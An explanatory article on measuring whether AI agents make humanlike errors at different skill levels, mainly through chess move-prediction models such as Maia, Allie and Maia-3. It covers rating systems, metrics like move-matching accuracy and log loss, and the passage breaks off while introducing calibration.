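# Measuring how humanlike an agent's errors are across levels of human expertise

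## What it means to err like a person of a given skill level

Research on humanlike error compares the mistakes of artificial agents with those people make on the same tasks. Most comparisons between machines and people report only a score, such as the share of questions answered correctly or games won. A score leaves out the agent's error profile, meaning which items it gets wrong, how often, how badly and in what way. Because beginners and experts make different mistakes, researchers usually compare the agent with a skill stratum, a group of people of similar measured ability, such as chess players rated 1500 to 1599.

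Measuring how humanlike errors are helps in building practice opponents for chess sites that lose the way a club player does, and tutoring software that predicts where a student will make mistakes. Cognitive scientists treat shared errors as evidence of shared ways of processing information. Xu and Bikakis (2024), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, argue that such similarity could also help people decide whether to trust systems too complex to inspect directly. The methods range from predicting single decisions to asking judges to tell machine from person, a test Alan Turing first described using a game of chess.

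### Equal scores, different mistakes

Suppose a large group of adults takes a ten-question test and averages 7 out of 10. Three agents take the same test, and each scores 7. The table shows the share of adults who missed each question and marks the questions each agent missed.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who missed it | 5% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 40% | 45% | 65% | 70% |
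| Agent A | | | | | | | | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Agent B | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | | | | | | | |
| Agent C | | ✗ | | | ✗ | | | | ✗ | |

Agents A, B and C all have average scores, so the scores alone don't show how their errors differ. Agent A missed questions that people tend to miss. On average, 60% of the group missed each one. For agent B the figure is 7%, because B missed the three easiest questions and solved the ones that most people missed. Agent C missed three questions at random, and its figure is 30%, the same as the group's overall error rate.

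### Four meanings of "humanlike errors"

In the loosest sense, an agent errs like a person of a given skill level if it errs at the same rate. All three agents do, and B shows how little that implies. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) starts from the point that a person and a machine with similar accuracy may still make very different decisions.

Making errors on the same items as people is a stricter standard than matching their error rate, but an agent can come close to meeting it while still failing too often or too rarely. If people miss three of ten questions on average and an agent misses the six they find hardest, the agent finds the same questions difficult but fails twice as often. Its wrong answers may also be gibberish that no person would write. Researchers measure this overlap with error consistency, usually Cohen's kappa, which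 corrects for the agreement expected from the two agents' accuracies alone.

Two agents can also be compared by which wrong answers they give. Asked for 52 − 27, many children subtract the smaller digit from the larger in each column and write 35. Tutoring software could make the same mistake as a child whenever both fail a subtraction problem, yet fail only one problem in fifty where the child fails one in three, and mostly on problems the child gets right. Xu and Bikakis's misclassification agreement measures how often two agents give the same wrong answer, counting only the items both got wrong. A companion measure compares the overall pattern of confusions, such as how often cats are labelled as dogs, and doesn't require the two agents to fail on the same pictures.

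*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compared people and vision models on distorted photographs. Under moderate distortion, when a model and a person both misnamed a picture, several models chose the same wrong name as the person nearly as often as a second person did. However, the models agreed with people less than people agreed with one another on which pictures they misnamed.

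In the last meaning, an agent errs like people of a given skill level if its mix of small and large errors matches theirs. Two clerks may each get one invoice in a hundred wrong, but one is off by a few cents and the other misplaces the decimal point. A third clerk might match the first clerk's mix of small and large errors while making them half as often, on different invoices, and with different wrong amounts.

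The four measures are not fully independent. An agent that misses exactly the items a person misses must have the same error rate, and one that gives the person's answer to every item matches on all four. Without exact agreement, a result on one measure is little guide to the others, and which ones matter depends on the purpose. A tutor needs the agent to miss the same items as a student and give the same wrong answers, while someone insuring the clerks would care mostly about how severe the errors are.

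### Measuring skill and grouping people

To compare an agent with people of a given level, researchers need a measure of level. Chess has an unusually good one in the rating system devised by Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the stronger player's expected score, where a win counts 1 and a draw one half. For a rating advantage of d points:

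expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With a 200-point advantage, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, so the expected score is 1/1.316, or 0.76. The official conversion table of the International Chess Federation (FIDE, 2023) gives the same figure. A player could average 0.76 over 100 games with 76 wins and 24 losses, or with 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses. FIDE updates ratings monthly. It adds up the differences between a player's actual and expected scores in that month's games and multiplies the sum by 20 for most established players below 2400. In this example, a win adds 4.8 points to the favourite's rating update and a loss subtracts 15.2.

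Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and only within one pool of players. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) gives the normal range as about 500 for beginners to 3000 for top professionals, but the same rating represents different ability in different pools. *Chess rating systems*, a help page on the large free chess site Lichess, says that users cannot compare ratings across sites. Sites use different formulas (Lichess uses Glicko-2, a descendant of Elo's system) and have different players.

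Rating pools also differ by time limit. Lichess keeps a separate rating for each speed of play. Its blitz games give each player only a few minutes, whereas games for FIDE's main rating give each player at least an hour. A Lichess blitz player rated 1600 and a FIDE player rated 1600 therefore belong to different strata. Even on a single site, the textbook formula for predicting scores from rating gaps is approximate. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, had to fit a new curve to Lichess games because the relationship between rating gap and score changed with the players' level and the time limit.

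Researchers usually divide the rating scale into bins. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg used bins 100 points wide and kept only games in which both players fell in the same bin. Bins group players by results, so two players rated 1550 can share a bin even if one has well-prepared openings and poor endgames and the other has the reverse. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, cite earlier work that reliably identified individual players from a few of their games. According to *Matilda* (2026), tuning a model to one person's games raised the share of that person's moves it predicted by four or five percentage points when it had at least 5,000 games to learn from. Players differ more within wide bins, such as the top one in *Otter* (2026), which includes everyone rated 2000 or more, from club players to titled ones.

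The error profile of a skill level is an average over different people, so an agent can match it without resembling any of them. If half the group always misses question 7 but not question 8, and the other half does the reverse, an agent that flips a separate coin for each question will match the group's average error rates. But it will sometimes miss both questions and sometimes neither, which no one in the group does. The sensible yardstick is the human-human ceiling, which is how well people at the same skill level match one another on the same measure.

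Players at different skill levels differ in where they err as well as how often. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, studied chess endgames that recur thousands of times in online play. Across all positions the error rate fell smoothly with rating, but in a few common ones stronger players erred more often than weaker ones. They also found that the position often mattered more than the player. Players rated 2700 erred more often in positions where 90% of the legal moves were mistakes than players rated 1200 did where 30% were. Comparing two agents' error rates is therefore risky unless both faced the same positions, or at least positions with a similar share of mistaken moves.

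### Why chess became the test case

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg give three reasons for working with chess. Computers play it better than any human, so a lack of playing strength does not limit which human levels they can imitate. Websites record each decision along with the position, the clock and both players' ratings. The range of skill, from total amateur to world champion, is among the widest of any game. The volume of chess data is hard to match elsewhere. Siu and Istead assembled about 5.2 billion Lichess games from 2013 to 2023 in *UniMaia* (2026).

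Chess programs long ago became too strong to be enjoyable opponents, so sites weakened them, mostly by limiting how far ahead they could search. The weakened programs lost often enough, but players complained that they did not lose like people. Agents B and C have the same problem. This complaint led McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg to build the Maia models, which learn to predict the moves of players in a given rating band.

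### How an engine grades a move

A chess engine such as Stockfish searches possible moves and replies, scores the positions they lead to, and uses those scores to evaluate the current position as a single number. The traditional unit is the centipawn, a hundredth of a pawn's value. A move's centipawn loss is the difference between its evaluation and that of the engine's best move. If the best move leads to an evaluation of +50 and the player's move leads to −70, the loss is 120 centipawns.

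The unit is less solid than it sounds. The documentation of Stockfish explains that the program now ties an advantage of one pawn to a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong copy of itself. And equal losses are not equally serious. To deal with this, Lichess converts centipawns into a winning chance:

winning chance (%) = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × centipawns))

Losing 300 centipawns cuts a player's chance of winning from 50% to about 25% in an even position, but only from about 96% to 90% when the player is already 900 centipawns ahead.

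A blunder is a move that sharply lowers the chance of winning, but the threshold varies by study. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg set it at 10 percentage points, using their own table of winning chances. *LLM CHESS* (2025) defines a blunder as a drop of 30 points, a mistake as 20 and an inaccuracy as 10. The 25-point drop above would be a blunder by the first standard but only a mistake by the second, so blunder rates from different papers shouldn't be compared without checking the thresholds.

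Anderson and colleagues studied only chess positions with at most six pieces, which computers have solved completely. They counted a blunder whenever a player turned a forced win into a draw or loss, or a forced draw into a loss. This definition is exact and doesn't rely on engine estimates, but it excludes positions with more than six pieces, which make up most of the game.

An engine's grade also assumes engine-level play afterwards. Park took 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish evaluated as even to within 10 centipawns and found that human results from them leaned to one side, typically by about two percentage points, and in a consistent direction across separate groups of accounts. This lean is small. A larger problem, which Lichess concedes, is that Stockfish's evaluation shows whether a move is sound but not how hard it was to find. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for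 humans* (2025) suggests that positions simple for strong players may be serious problems for beginners. A move that loses 200 centipawns to a reply no 1200-rated opponent would notice is therefore graded as a large error, even though it often does no harm in the game.

### Predicted probabilities and how a model plays

A model of human play usually gives every legal move a probability, which is an estimate of how often players of the chosen rating would make that move in that position. It might give 40% to one move, 35% to another and 25% to a third. The model always makes the 40% move under top-choice play. Under sampled play, it picks a move at random according to these probabilities, so it makes the 25% move a quarter of the time.

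The choice between sampled play and top-choice play changes how strong the model is and which errors it makes. If each question in the ten-question test has a single popular wrong answer, a model that knows the group's percentages perfectly averages 7 under sampled play, like the group. Under top-choice play it misses only questions 9 and 10, the two that most people miss, and scores 8 every time. If the wrong answers were scattered, so that none was as common as the right one, it would score 10. Top-choice play removes the errors that only a minority makes on a given question, and those add up to a large part of the group's mistakes.

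The same thing happens in chess. *Otter* notes that a model predicting the most common move will always underrepresent blunders, since any particular blunder is rare. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on human games and sampled its moves at low temperature, which shifts probability towards the most likely moves. The model sometimes played better than every player whose games it had learned from.

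Sampled play keeps the rare errors but scores lower than top-choice play on the most common measure of success, the share of human moves that the model reproduces. If people really choose those three moves 40%, 35% and 25% of the time, top-choice play matches them in 40% of cases. Sampled play matches them in 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25², or 34.5%, even though its mix of moves is exactly theirs. Siu and Istead therefore report both the accuracy of their models' top move and the average probability the models give to the move the person made.

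## Move matching: predicting what a player of a given rating will do

The most common test of humanlike play takes positions from recorded games and measures a model's move-matching accuracy, which is how often its most probable move is the one the person made. The test is strict, because a different move counts as a miss even if it is as good or as bad as the person's. It also gives equal weight to good moves and mistakes, and since most moves in most games are reasonable, a model can score well without predicting many errors.

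### The Maia protocol

Most later work follows the version of the test that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg designed for the Maia models, using Lichess games from December 2019. It has five steps:

1. Sort games between players from the same 100-point rating bin into nine groups, from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999.
2. Draw 10,000 games from each group, leaving out the formats in which each player has a minute or less for the whole game.
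3. Drop the first 10 half-moves of each game (a half-move is one move by one player), because many players have memorised their openings.
4. Drop every move that a player made with under 30 seconds left, since such moves can be close to random.
5. Give the model each remaining position, about 500,000 per bin, and count how often its top choice matches the person's move.

A model's accuracy, plotted against the nine rating bins, should be high, and it should peak at the rating the model is supposed to imitate and fall on both sides. Players of different strength make different moves, so a model that fits 1500-rated players closely should fit 1100-rated and 1900-rated players less well. Requiring a peak rules out models that are right only on moves nearly everyone makes, such as recapturing a piece.

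### Why weakened engines fail

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested 15 versions of Stockfish, with search depths from 1 to 15, to check the complaint that weakened engines do not play like people. They matched between 33% and 41% of human moves, and every version matched stronger players more often than weaker ones. The depth-15 version matched players rated 1900 about five percentage points more often than players rated 1100. Even the depth-1 version, by far the weakest, matched players rated 1900 most often.

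Stockfish's accuracy did not follow its playing strength either. The depth-1 version peaked at 39.1%, depth 5 at 35.4% and depth 15 at 41.1%, while depths 11, 13 and 15 had almost identical curves despite clear differences in strength. The strongest version was the best at predicting even fairly weak players.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learns by playing against itself, can be weakened by stopping its training early. The researchers tested eight snapshots from its training. The best matched 46% of the players' moves, but the snapshots' accuracy changed little with the players' rating. One mid-strength snapshot matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

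Both methods made the engines lose more games, but neither made them err like weaker people. One likely reason is that an engine with a depth limit still calculates as well as before up to that depth and misses only what lies beyond it. A beginner, by contrast, may overlook a one-move threat and still carry out a familiar plan five moves long.

Stronger engines still predict human moves less accurately than Maia. In 2026, Siu and Istead tested a much newer Leela network, without search, on games from the Maia benchmark. It matched 43% of human moves, eight percentage points fewer than the original Maia models on the same positions.

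### Learning from human games

The Maia models use the same type of network as Leela but learn from people's games instead of self-play. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained one model for each rating bin on 12 million games to predict the player's next move. The models' peak accuracies ranged from 50.8% for the 1100 model to 52.9% for the 1900 model. The lowest accuracy, from the 1900 model predicting 1100-rated players, was 46%, which equaled the best result from any engine.

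The Maia curves also had the required shape, with each model's accuracy peaking near the rating bin it was trained on. Most peaked slightly too high, usually by one bin. This may be because stronger players are easier to predict in general, which would push every model's peak upwards. Siu and Istead found that accuracy tends to rise with both players' ratings.

The peaks are broad, however. The 1100 and 1900 models chose the same move in 65% of positions, and the most similar pairs of models agreed in 79%. For players rated 1100, using the model trained on players 800 points stronger lowered accuracy by only about five percentage points. Most of what these models learned is common to all the levels, and a model can be only slightly less accurate than another even when the level it imitates is far off.

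Two design choices show how predicting people differs from playing well. Adding a small search to Maia lowered its prediction accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. Giving it the previous 12 half-moves raised accuracy by about 3 points. The best move in a chess position hardly ever depends on how the position arose, but people follow plans, and their recent moves reveal those plans.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained a separate network to predict only whether the person is about to blunder, by their 10-point threshold. Half the test moves were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The network was right 67.7% of the time from the board alone, and 71.7% when it also received information such as the players' ratings and remaining time. It did far better at this task than the move-predicting models, so the best available model for predicting moves may not be the best for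 predicting blunders.

### Maia-2 and coherence across ratings

Because the nine Maia models were trained separately, their combined predictions can imply that people improve in strange ways. For example, they might predict that players rated 1400 find the right move, players rated 1500 blunder and players rated 1600 find the right move again. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaces them with one network that takes both players' rating categories as inputs. The network was trained on 169 million games, including many between players of unequal strength, which were absent from the original models' training data.

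On the original test games, Maia-2 averaged 53.25% over three broad skill groups, against 51.39% for the best single Maia model. That comparison favors Maia-2 because it uses the same Maia model for every group. Choosing the best of three Maia models (1100, 1500 and 1900) for each group raises the Maia average to 52.43% and cuts Maia-2's lead from about 1.9 percentage points to about 0.8.

Tang and colleagues also introduced a test of coherence. For each position, they raised the rating step by step and checked whether the predicted probability of the correct move rose every time. It did in 27% of positions for Maia-2 and 1% for the Maia models. The test is strict because one tiny dip at any step counts as a failure. In a looser version, the model's top choice must switch once from a worse move to the best one and stay there. This happened in about 22% of positions for Maia-2 and 17% for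 the Maia models, so the gain in coherence is much smaller for the moves the models would play.

A perfect model would not score 100% on either test. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's endgame data include common positions in which stronger players err more often than weaker ones, and a faithful model should reproduce that pattern. Tang and colleagues therefore designed the network to encourage coherence without enforcing it.

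Maia-2 can also separate the effect of a player's own rating from the effect of the opponent's. With the position held fixed, changing the player's rating altered the predicted move in up to 22% of cases, while changing the opponent's rating altered it in at most 6%.

### Allie and Maia-3

Zhang and colleagues treated move prediction as language modelling. Their model, Allie, takes the sequence of moves in a game so far and predicts the next one. They trained it on 91 million blitz games and tested it on 884,049 positions, which remained after they applied filters like Maia's to other blitz games from 2022. Allie matched 55.7% of the moves. GPT-3.5, a general language model, matched 53.7% when given the games as text.

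Monroe and colleagues used the same positions to test Maia-3, which represents the board as 64 squares and learns how those squares relate to one another. The table gives the main results, each with a margin of error of about 0.1 points. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network, and the number of them is a rough measure of its size.

| Model | Parameters | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|
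| Maia, using the model nearest the player's rating | 92 million in nine models | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| Allie | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, small | 5 million | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, medium | 23 million | 56.6% |
| Maia-3, large | 79 million | 57.1% |

Part of the gap between the older and newer models comes from their inputs. Allie gets the whole game so far, Maia-3 gets the current position and the previous seven, and Maia-2 gets only the current position. Removing the earlier positions lowered the small Maia-3's accuracy from 55.4% to 54.0%, while going back 31 positions instead of seven did not improve it. The Maia figure may also be too low, since Monroe and colleagues list that model as running without the earlier moves, which added about three points in the 2020 study.

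Maia-3 also handles ratings differently from Maia-2, which learns a separate list of numbers for each rating category. Maia-3 learns only two such lists, one standing for a rating of 0 and the other for a rating of 5000, and mixes them. For a player rated k, the input is:

input(k) = γ × weak + (1 − γ) × strong, where γ = (5000 − k) / 5000

For a player rated 1500, γ is 0.7, so the input is 70% weak and 30% strong. At 1600 it is 68% weak and 32% strong. The program computes one mixture for each player and attaches both mixtures to all 64 squares. The rest of the network has to learn from the games how a small shift in the mixture changes the moves people choose. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) changed only the rating input of a Maia-3 model, and the model drew more on its later layers at higher ratings.

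Mixing lets a user request any rating, and neighbouring ratings always get similar inputs. The drawback is that a user can request 3100 as easily as 1500, even though the model was trained on far fewer games at 3100.

As of early December 2026, no later model appears to have reported a higher score on these 884,049 positions. *Amadeus* (September 2026) builds on Maia-3 and still cites 57.1%. Two other recent papers, *Otter* and *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026), give their models clock information, which Maia-3 lacks. This information matters most for the hurried moves that the standard test excludes.

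### Why scores from different tests cannot be compared

The same model can score quite differently on different sets of positions. Siu and Istead ran several models on several test sets, and Allie scored 53.9% on one mixed set of Lichess games and 57.2% on the Maia benchmark. Maia-3 leads Allie by 1.4 points on identical positions, but comparing Allie's 57.2% with Maia-3's 57.1% from a different set of positions would make the two models look equally good.

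Even the ranking of the models can change with the test set. The original Maia models beat Maia-2 by 48.0% to 44.5% on the mixed set, but Maia-2 beat them by 52.3% to 50.4% on the blitz games collected for Allie. A model's score on a set depends on the players' ratings, the time limits and how many positions have an obvious move. Zhang and colleagues found, for example, that Allie predicted 74% of castling moves and 87% of pawn promotions, and that its accuracy rose sharply near the end of games.

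Small differences in the filters are easy to miss. Zhang and colleagues dropped the first five moves of each game, which is 10 half-moves if both players' moves count. Monroe and colleagues describe the same test set as lacking the first 10 moves, and *Matilda* treats this as 20 half-moves. A comparison is safe when every model is run on the same positions, with the same filters and the inputs that model needs.

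### How high could a score go?

A score of 57% sounds low, but 100% is out of reach. In the earlier example, where players split 40%, 35% and 25% over three moves, no predictor that has only the position and the rating can be right more than 40% of the time. Over a whole test set:

highest possible accuracy = the average, over all positions, of the share of players who make the commonest move

If a test consisted of three positions, and 95% of players chose the most common move in the first (an obvious recapture), 60% in the second and 30% in the third, the highest expected move-matching accuracy would be their average, 61.7%.

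This limit is higher than the human-human ceiling. Two players drawn at random from the group in that example agree only 34.5% of the time, the same rate as for sampled play. A model's top choice can therefore match people more often than they match one another, because it leaves out the variety in their play. A higher match rate of this kind doesn't make the model more human than a person, so the human-human ceiling should be used to judge sampled play, not top-choice play. On the blitz games collected for Allie, Siu and Istead found that Allie's top choice matched 56.4% of moves, while Allie gave the person's move an average probability of 44.1%.

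The limit also depends on the predictor's inputs. Suppose half the players at a rating attack in a certain position and half defend. With only the position and rating, the limit is 50%. If the attackers always prepare with a particular earlier move and the defenders never do, a predictor that also has the earlier moves can reach 100%. Some of one model's errors that look random could therefore be avoided by a model with more information.

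Nobody appears to have measured the limit for ordinary middlegame positions. That would require many players of the same rating to face the same position, and most positions after the opening occur only once. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg collected positions that had occurred more than 10 times, almost all came from the beginning or end of a game. They used these positions to test predictions of whether more than 10% of players would blunder. A network of the same design was right 75.3% of the time on this task and 67.7% of the time when predicting whether one person would blunder. The two tests used different positions, but the gap is consistent with the idea that an individual's choice contains noise that averages out over a group.

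The best evidence on how near current models are to the limit comes from making them larger. If a bigger network no longer predicts better, there may be little left to predict. *Matilda* compares Maia-2 and two sizes of Maia-3 on the same decisions from rapid games, which are slower than blitz:

| Player's rating | Maia-2 | Maia-3, medium | Maia-3, large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900–1200 | 48.7% | 51.9% | 52.1% |
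| 1500–1800 | 51.3% | 54.6% | 55.1% |
| 2100–2300 | 51.8% | 56.8% | 58.8% |
| 2500–2800 | 52.0% | 58.8% | 61.2% |
| 2800 and above | 48.5% | 56.8% | 58.0% |

More than tripling the size of Maia-3 raised its accuracy by 0.2 points for the weakest group and 2.4 points for players rated 2500 to 2800. Monroe and colleagues found the same pattern in blitz. They suggest that weaker players' moves are simple to model but inconsistent, so even a small network soon learns whatever is predictable in them. Stronger players, in their view, are more consistent, but the reasons for their moves are harder to learn. They think accuracy levels off at around 50% for low and intermediate ratings.

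A plateau can also come from a model's design. Zhang and colleagues found that doubling Allie's size barely helped, and concluded that the supply of human games was the constraint. Maia-3 later predicted human moves better than Allie with less than a quarter of the parameters. Maia-3 was trained on different games, so its design may not account for all of the improvement, but its results show that Allie had not reached the limit of how well human moves can be predicted.

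Knowing the individual player should raise the limit too, though the gains so far have varied. In *Matilda*, fitting a short list of numbers to each player reduced log loss by 1.1% for club players. The largest reduction, 1.4%, was for those rated 1000 to 1250. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) tuned Maia-2 to individual strong players and improved mean accuracy by only 0.5%. The larger gains mentioned earlier required thousands of games from each player.

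These results suggest that for players below about 1800, models that use the position, the ratings and the recent moves are probably close to the best accuracy those inputs allow. Further progress below 1800 would have to come mainly from information about the individual player or the clock. Above 2000, there is still clear room for better models.

### Where prediction breaks down at the top

Maia-3's accuracy rises with rating up to about 2800 and then falls, partly because of its training data. Monroe and colleagues balanced the games over 100-point bins up to 2600 but put all higher-rated games into a single bin, so players rated 2700 and 3200 shared the same small allotment. *Matilda* shows the effect in one middlegame position, where raising the rating input to 3200 cut the probability of the model's top move from 0.65 to 0.27, a larger change than so few games are likely to justify.

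The other possible cause is that very strong players calculate, and a network that recognises typical moves without searching cannot reproduce their calculations. Zhang and colleagues had already found that adding search improved Allie's predictions for players rated 2300 and above. Their search used Allie's own estimates of who was winning and went further in positions where Allie predicted that a person would think for longer.

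The Matilda model combines Maia-3 with an outside engine, Stockfish. Maia-3 first proposes its 16 most probable moves. Even for players rated above 3000, these include the move the player made 99.7% of the time. Stockfish then scores the 16 moves, and a small network trained on strong players' games uses the scores to adjust Maia-3's probabilities.

For blitz players rated above 3000, this raised top-choice accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1%. With rapid games included and the numbers describing each player added, accuracy rose from 61.1% to 68.4%. Almost all the improvement was among the highest-rated players. Between 2500 and 2800, accuracy rose by only 0.1 or 0.2 points. The group above 3000 had only 105 players after the removal of engine accounts and flagged cheaters, but 91% of them became easier to predict.

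*Matilda* tests whether Stockfish's scores caused the improvement by comparing two smaller versions of its model trained on the same games, one with the scores and one without. The version without them reduced log loss by only about 0.5% relative to Maia-3. Adding the scores reduced it by a further 9.6% for players above 3000. The largest gain came in positions where the move Maia-3 rated most likely failed for tactical reasons and the player chose Stockfish's top move.

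Among players rated 2800 and above, Matilda's log loss was 34.5% lower than Maia-3's on moves that matched Stockfish's first choice, but 3.8% higher on all other moves. Those other moves include all of the players' mistakes, though not all of them are mistakes. Matilda scores higher overall because it predicts experts' good moves better, even though it predicts their errors somewhat worse.

This also helps explain why search hurt the original Maia models but helped Matilda. The 2020 study covered players rated 1100 to 1900, who often miss what a search finds. Matilda uses no engine scores for players below 2500, and its predictions for them are almost the same as Maia-3's.

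### Go

Go can be used to test whether this pattern is specific to chess. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, has a network that imitates human players. The network takes as input an amateur's rank or, for a professional, the year of play, because professional style has changed over time. *Matilda* applies the same method to this network, using KataGo's own search instead of Stockfish.

For strong amateurs, search made practically no difference. Log loss got 0.12% worse for players ranked 5 or 6 dan (advanced amateur grades) and 0.04% better for those ranked 7 dan or higher. For professionals, it improved by 1.8% in games from 2014–15 and by 2.2% in games from 2025. The difference between the two periods is within the margin of error. Professionals couldn't yet study with superhuman programs in 2014–15, so the benefit of search can't simply reflect moves they had memorised from a computer.

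The improvement for Go professionals is far smaller than the 22% reduction in log loss for chess players above 3000. The two are hard to compare because the Go models for professionals learned from only about 40,000 decisions and the chess model from millions. The Go network had also seen plenty of professional play, while Maia-3 had learned little about ratings above 2600, so some of the chess improvement may come from filling that gap rather than from capturing how grandmasters calculate.

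## Matching the whole distribution of errors

A model can predict people's moves better than any other model and still imitate them poorly. Suppose that in one position, 55% of players at a given skill level make the best move, 30% make a tempting mistake and 15% make another mistake. A model that estimates these shares perfectly but always plays the most likely move will match 55% of the players and never make the mistakes that the other 45% make.

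When its moves are sampled, the same model errs 45% of the time, as the players do, but matches a given player's move only 41.5% of the time. An agent that makes none of the players' mistakes therefore scores 13.5 points higher on move-matching accuracy than one that makes them at the same rate as the players.

Top-choice play still reproduces a mistake when that mistake is the most popular move. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that even when a player makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving a queen to be captured, Maia predicts the exact move more than a quarter of the time, though this is far below its accuracy on ordinary moves. Tang and colleagues found that the accuracy of Maia-2 and the earlier Maia models generally falls as the human move gets worse.

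### Why top-choice play is stronger than the people it imitates

The Maia team compares playing against the model trained on 1100-rated players to playing against a committee of those players. Each member makes individual mistakes, which the others outvote. According to Anderson and colleagues, this outvoting is why every Maia model plays above the level of its training games.

The ratings of the public bots only partly agree with this. Lichess has listed a blitz rating of 1446 for the bot trained on 1100-rated players, but only 1686 for the bot trained on 1900-rated players, about 200 points below its training level. A bot's rating depends partly on who chooses to play it. Another likely reason for the lower rating is that strong players calculate, and a network without search loses more by not calculating than it gains from the vote.

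In *Transcendence*, Zhang and colleagues worked out when the vote helps. A model that learns the players' choices perfectly gives each move the average of the probabilities the players give it. If the model samples from these averages, the expected quality of its moves is the players' average, which cannot be higher than the best player's. To beat the best player, it has to sample at a lower temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, for instance, the usual method squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The 55%, 30% and 15% in the example become 73%, 22% and 5%, and the error rate falls from 45% to 27%. At temperatures near zero, the model almost always plays the most popular move.

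They then trained three models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, and estimated each model's strength from 300 games against Stockfish. At a temperature near zero, the 1000 and 1300 models both played at a rating of about 1500. For the 1000 model, lowering the temperature from 1 to almost 0 raised the share of moves that were Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The average chance of winning after a move rose by only about two percentage points, and much of that rise came from large gains in a few positions.

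The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed 1500. Zhang and colleagues think its training games were not varied enough. Adding the stronger players made the moves chosen in common positions less varied. A vote removes an error only if most voters avoid it. If 55% of the players in a stratum make the same mistake, top-choice play makes it every time, so it can exaggerate shared errors as well as remove scattered ones.

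Games against people give a more direct measure. Zhang and colleagues, who built Allie, had several programs play 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people on Lichess. For each 200-point range of opponent ratings, they estimated each program's strength from its results and compared it with its opponents' average rating. The last column gives the average gap.

| Program | Strength against 1100-rated players | Strength against 2500-rated players | Average gap |
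|---|---|---|---|
| Allie, sampled play at the opponent's rating | 1134 | 2136 | 127 |
| Allie, top-choice play at a rating of 2500 | 1799 | 2260 | 328 |
| Allie, with search that varies with predicted thinking time | 1196 | 2528 | 49 |
| Maia, using the model nearest the opponent's rating | 1251 | 2138 | 146 |

The figure of 1799 overstates the effect of top-choice play because that version always imitated players rated 2500. Against 2500-rated opponents, both versions without search used about the same rating setting, so the 124-point gap between them is a better estimate.

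Sampled play came within 34 rating points of the right strength against 1100-rated players but was about 360 points too weak against 2500-rated ones. A small excess of gross blunders can cause such a shortfall. If strong players blunder badly on 0.5% of moves, they do so at least once in about 18% of 40-move games, while a model that blunders badly on 2% of moves does so in about 55%. Playing strength is therefore a sensitive check on rare errors, though a weakened engine can also reach the right strength while making errors unlike a human's.

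### Log loss

Log loss uses the probability that the model gave to the move the person made, whether or not it was the model's top choice. If that probability is q, the loss is −ln q, which is 0.60 for a move rated at 55%, 1.20 at 30% and 1.90 at 15%. In the example position, a model that gives the three moves probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃ has an average loss of:

log loss = −(0.55 ln q₁ + 0.30 ln q₂ + 0.15 ln q₃)

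A model that reports the true probabilities scores 0.97. An overconfident model that reports 90%, 7% and 3% scores 1.38, and an underconfident one that reports 40%, 35% and 25% scores 1.03. All three have the same top choice, so they have the same move-matching accuracy.

No set of probabilities does better than the true one. Let p be the share of players who make a move and q the model's probability for it. The loss from reporting p minus the loss from reporting q is Σ p ln(q/p), summed over the moves. Because ln x is never greater than x − 1:

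Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ p(q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p = 1 − 1 = 0

The two sides are equal only if q = p for every move. Minimising log loss in training therefore pushes a model towards the true share of every move, including mistakes.

The lowest possible loss is above zero because the players' choices vary. It is 0.97 in the example and would be higher in a position where their choices vary more. As with accuracy, scores can be compared only if they are measured on the same positions.

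Some papers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the log loss. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain as if four moves were equally likely. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) compared Maia and Maia-2 on 225,280 blitz positions. Their accuracies were almost equal, at 51.3% and 51.5%, but Maia-2 had a lower perplexity, 4.53 compared with 5.45. Maia typically gave the person's move a probability of about 18%, and Maia-2 about 22%, an improvement that barely shows in their accuracies.

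Since most moves are reasonable, a model can lower its average loss without predicting mistakes any better. Computing log loss only on the moves where people erred doesn't fix this, because the proof above fails for positions chosen by what the person did. In the example, the model that did best on the players who erred would give the best move no probability. The same problem affects *Matilda*'s comparison, in which adding engine scores raised the loss on moves other than Stockfish's first choice. Any model that correctly gives good moves more probability must give the others less. Splitting the positions by rating, remaining time or anything else known before the move avoids this problem.

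### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. To test this, researchers group all the moves that the model rated at about 30%, check whether people made about 30% of them, and repeat the check for other probabilities. A common summary is the average gap:

calibration error = Σ (share of predictions in the group) × |average predicted probability − observed frequency|

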